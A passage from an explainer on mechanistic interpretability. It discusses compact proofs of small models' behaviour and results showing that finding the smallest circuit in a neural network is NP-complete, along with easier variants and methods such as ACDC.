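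The last column counts the values that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. The model's dimensions give it 8,320 parameters. Even the proof that leaves the fewest values unexplained leaves about half as many as the model has parameters, although the mechanism can be described in one sentence. One obstacle was the copying step, which Gross and colleagues couldn't check efficiently without calculating its full table of 64 × 64 values.

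Small approximation errors caused another problem. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each of which is close to a simple approximation. But a proof that approximates them separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the guarantee useless. In the real model, the errors mostly don't build up like this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't, which would be a serious obstacle in a model with dozens of layers.

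*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends this approach to MLP blocks, in networks trained to add numbers and take the remainder. Earlier accounts described the MLP by evaluating it on every input. By the standard of compact proofs, such a description shows no understanding of the MLP, however accurate the resulting table is.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, researchers may be unable to find it. Naming a circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small takes 6,400 bits, so there are about 2^6,400 such circuits. Having this many candidates doesn't by itself make the search hard, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them.

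Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that no such method is likely to work in general. In their basic problem, a researcher has a network M, one input x and a size limit u, and wants a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output:

```
C(x) = M(x)   with   |C| ≤ u
```

This problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. It is still hard if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

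The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The networks are plain MLPs, and the units are individual neurons. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in them, but Adolfi and colleagues don't prove them for graphs of attention heads or transcoder features.
- The circuit's output has to match exactly. Some of the proofs use networks with only 0 and 1 as inputs and outputs. Published circuits usually have to recover only a share of a logit difference, and Adolfi and colleagues leave this kind of tolerance to future work.
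- The results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

The results make it unlikely that any fast search can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. They don't imply that small circuits are rare or that explanations must be long.

Some easier problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as one that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary. A researcher can find one by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before that change gives the right output, and the last neuron switched off is necessary to it, though its other neurons may not be. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also removes parts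 one at a time, succeeds largely because it is suited to this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits it finds can be useful and still contain many unnecessary edges.

Testing for redundancy is also manageable if the set of parts is small. A researcher can remove each combination of neurons in a chosen set in turn and check whether the behaviour survives, however large the rest of the network is. Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a set of 50 has about 10^15.
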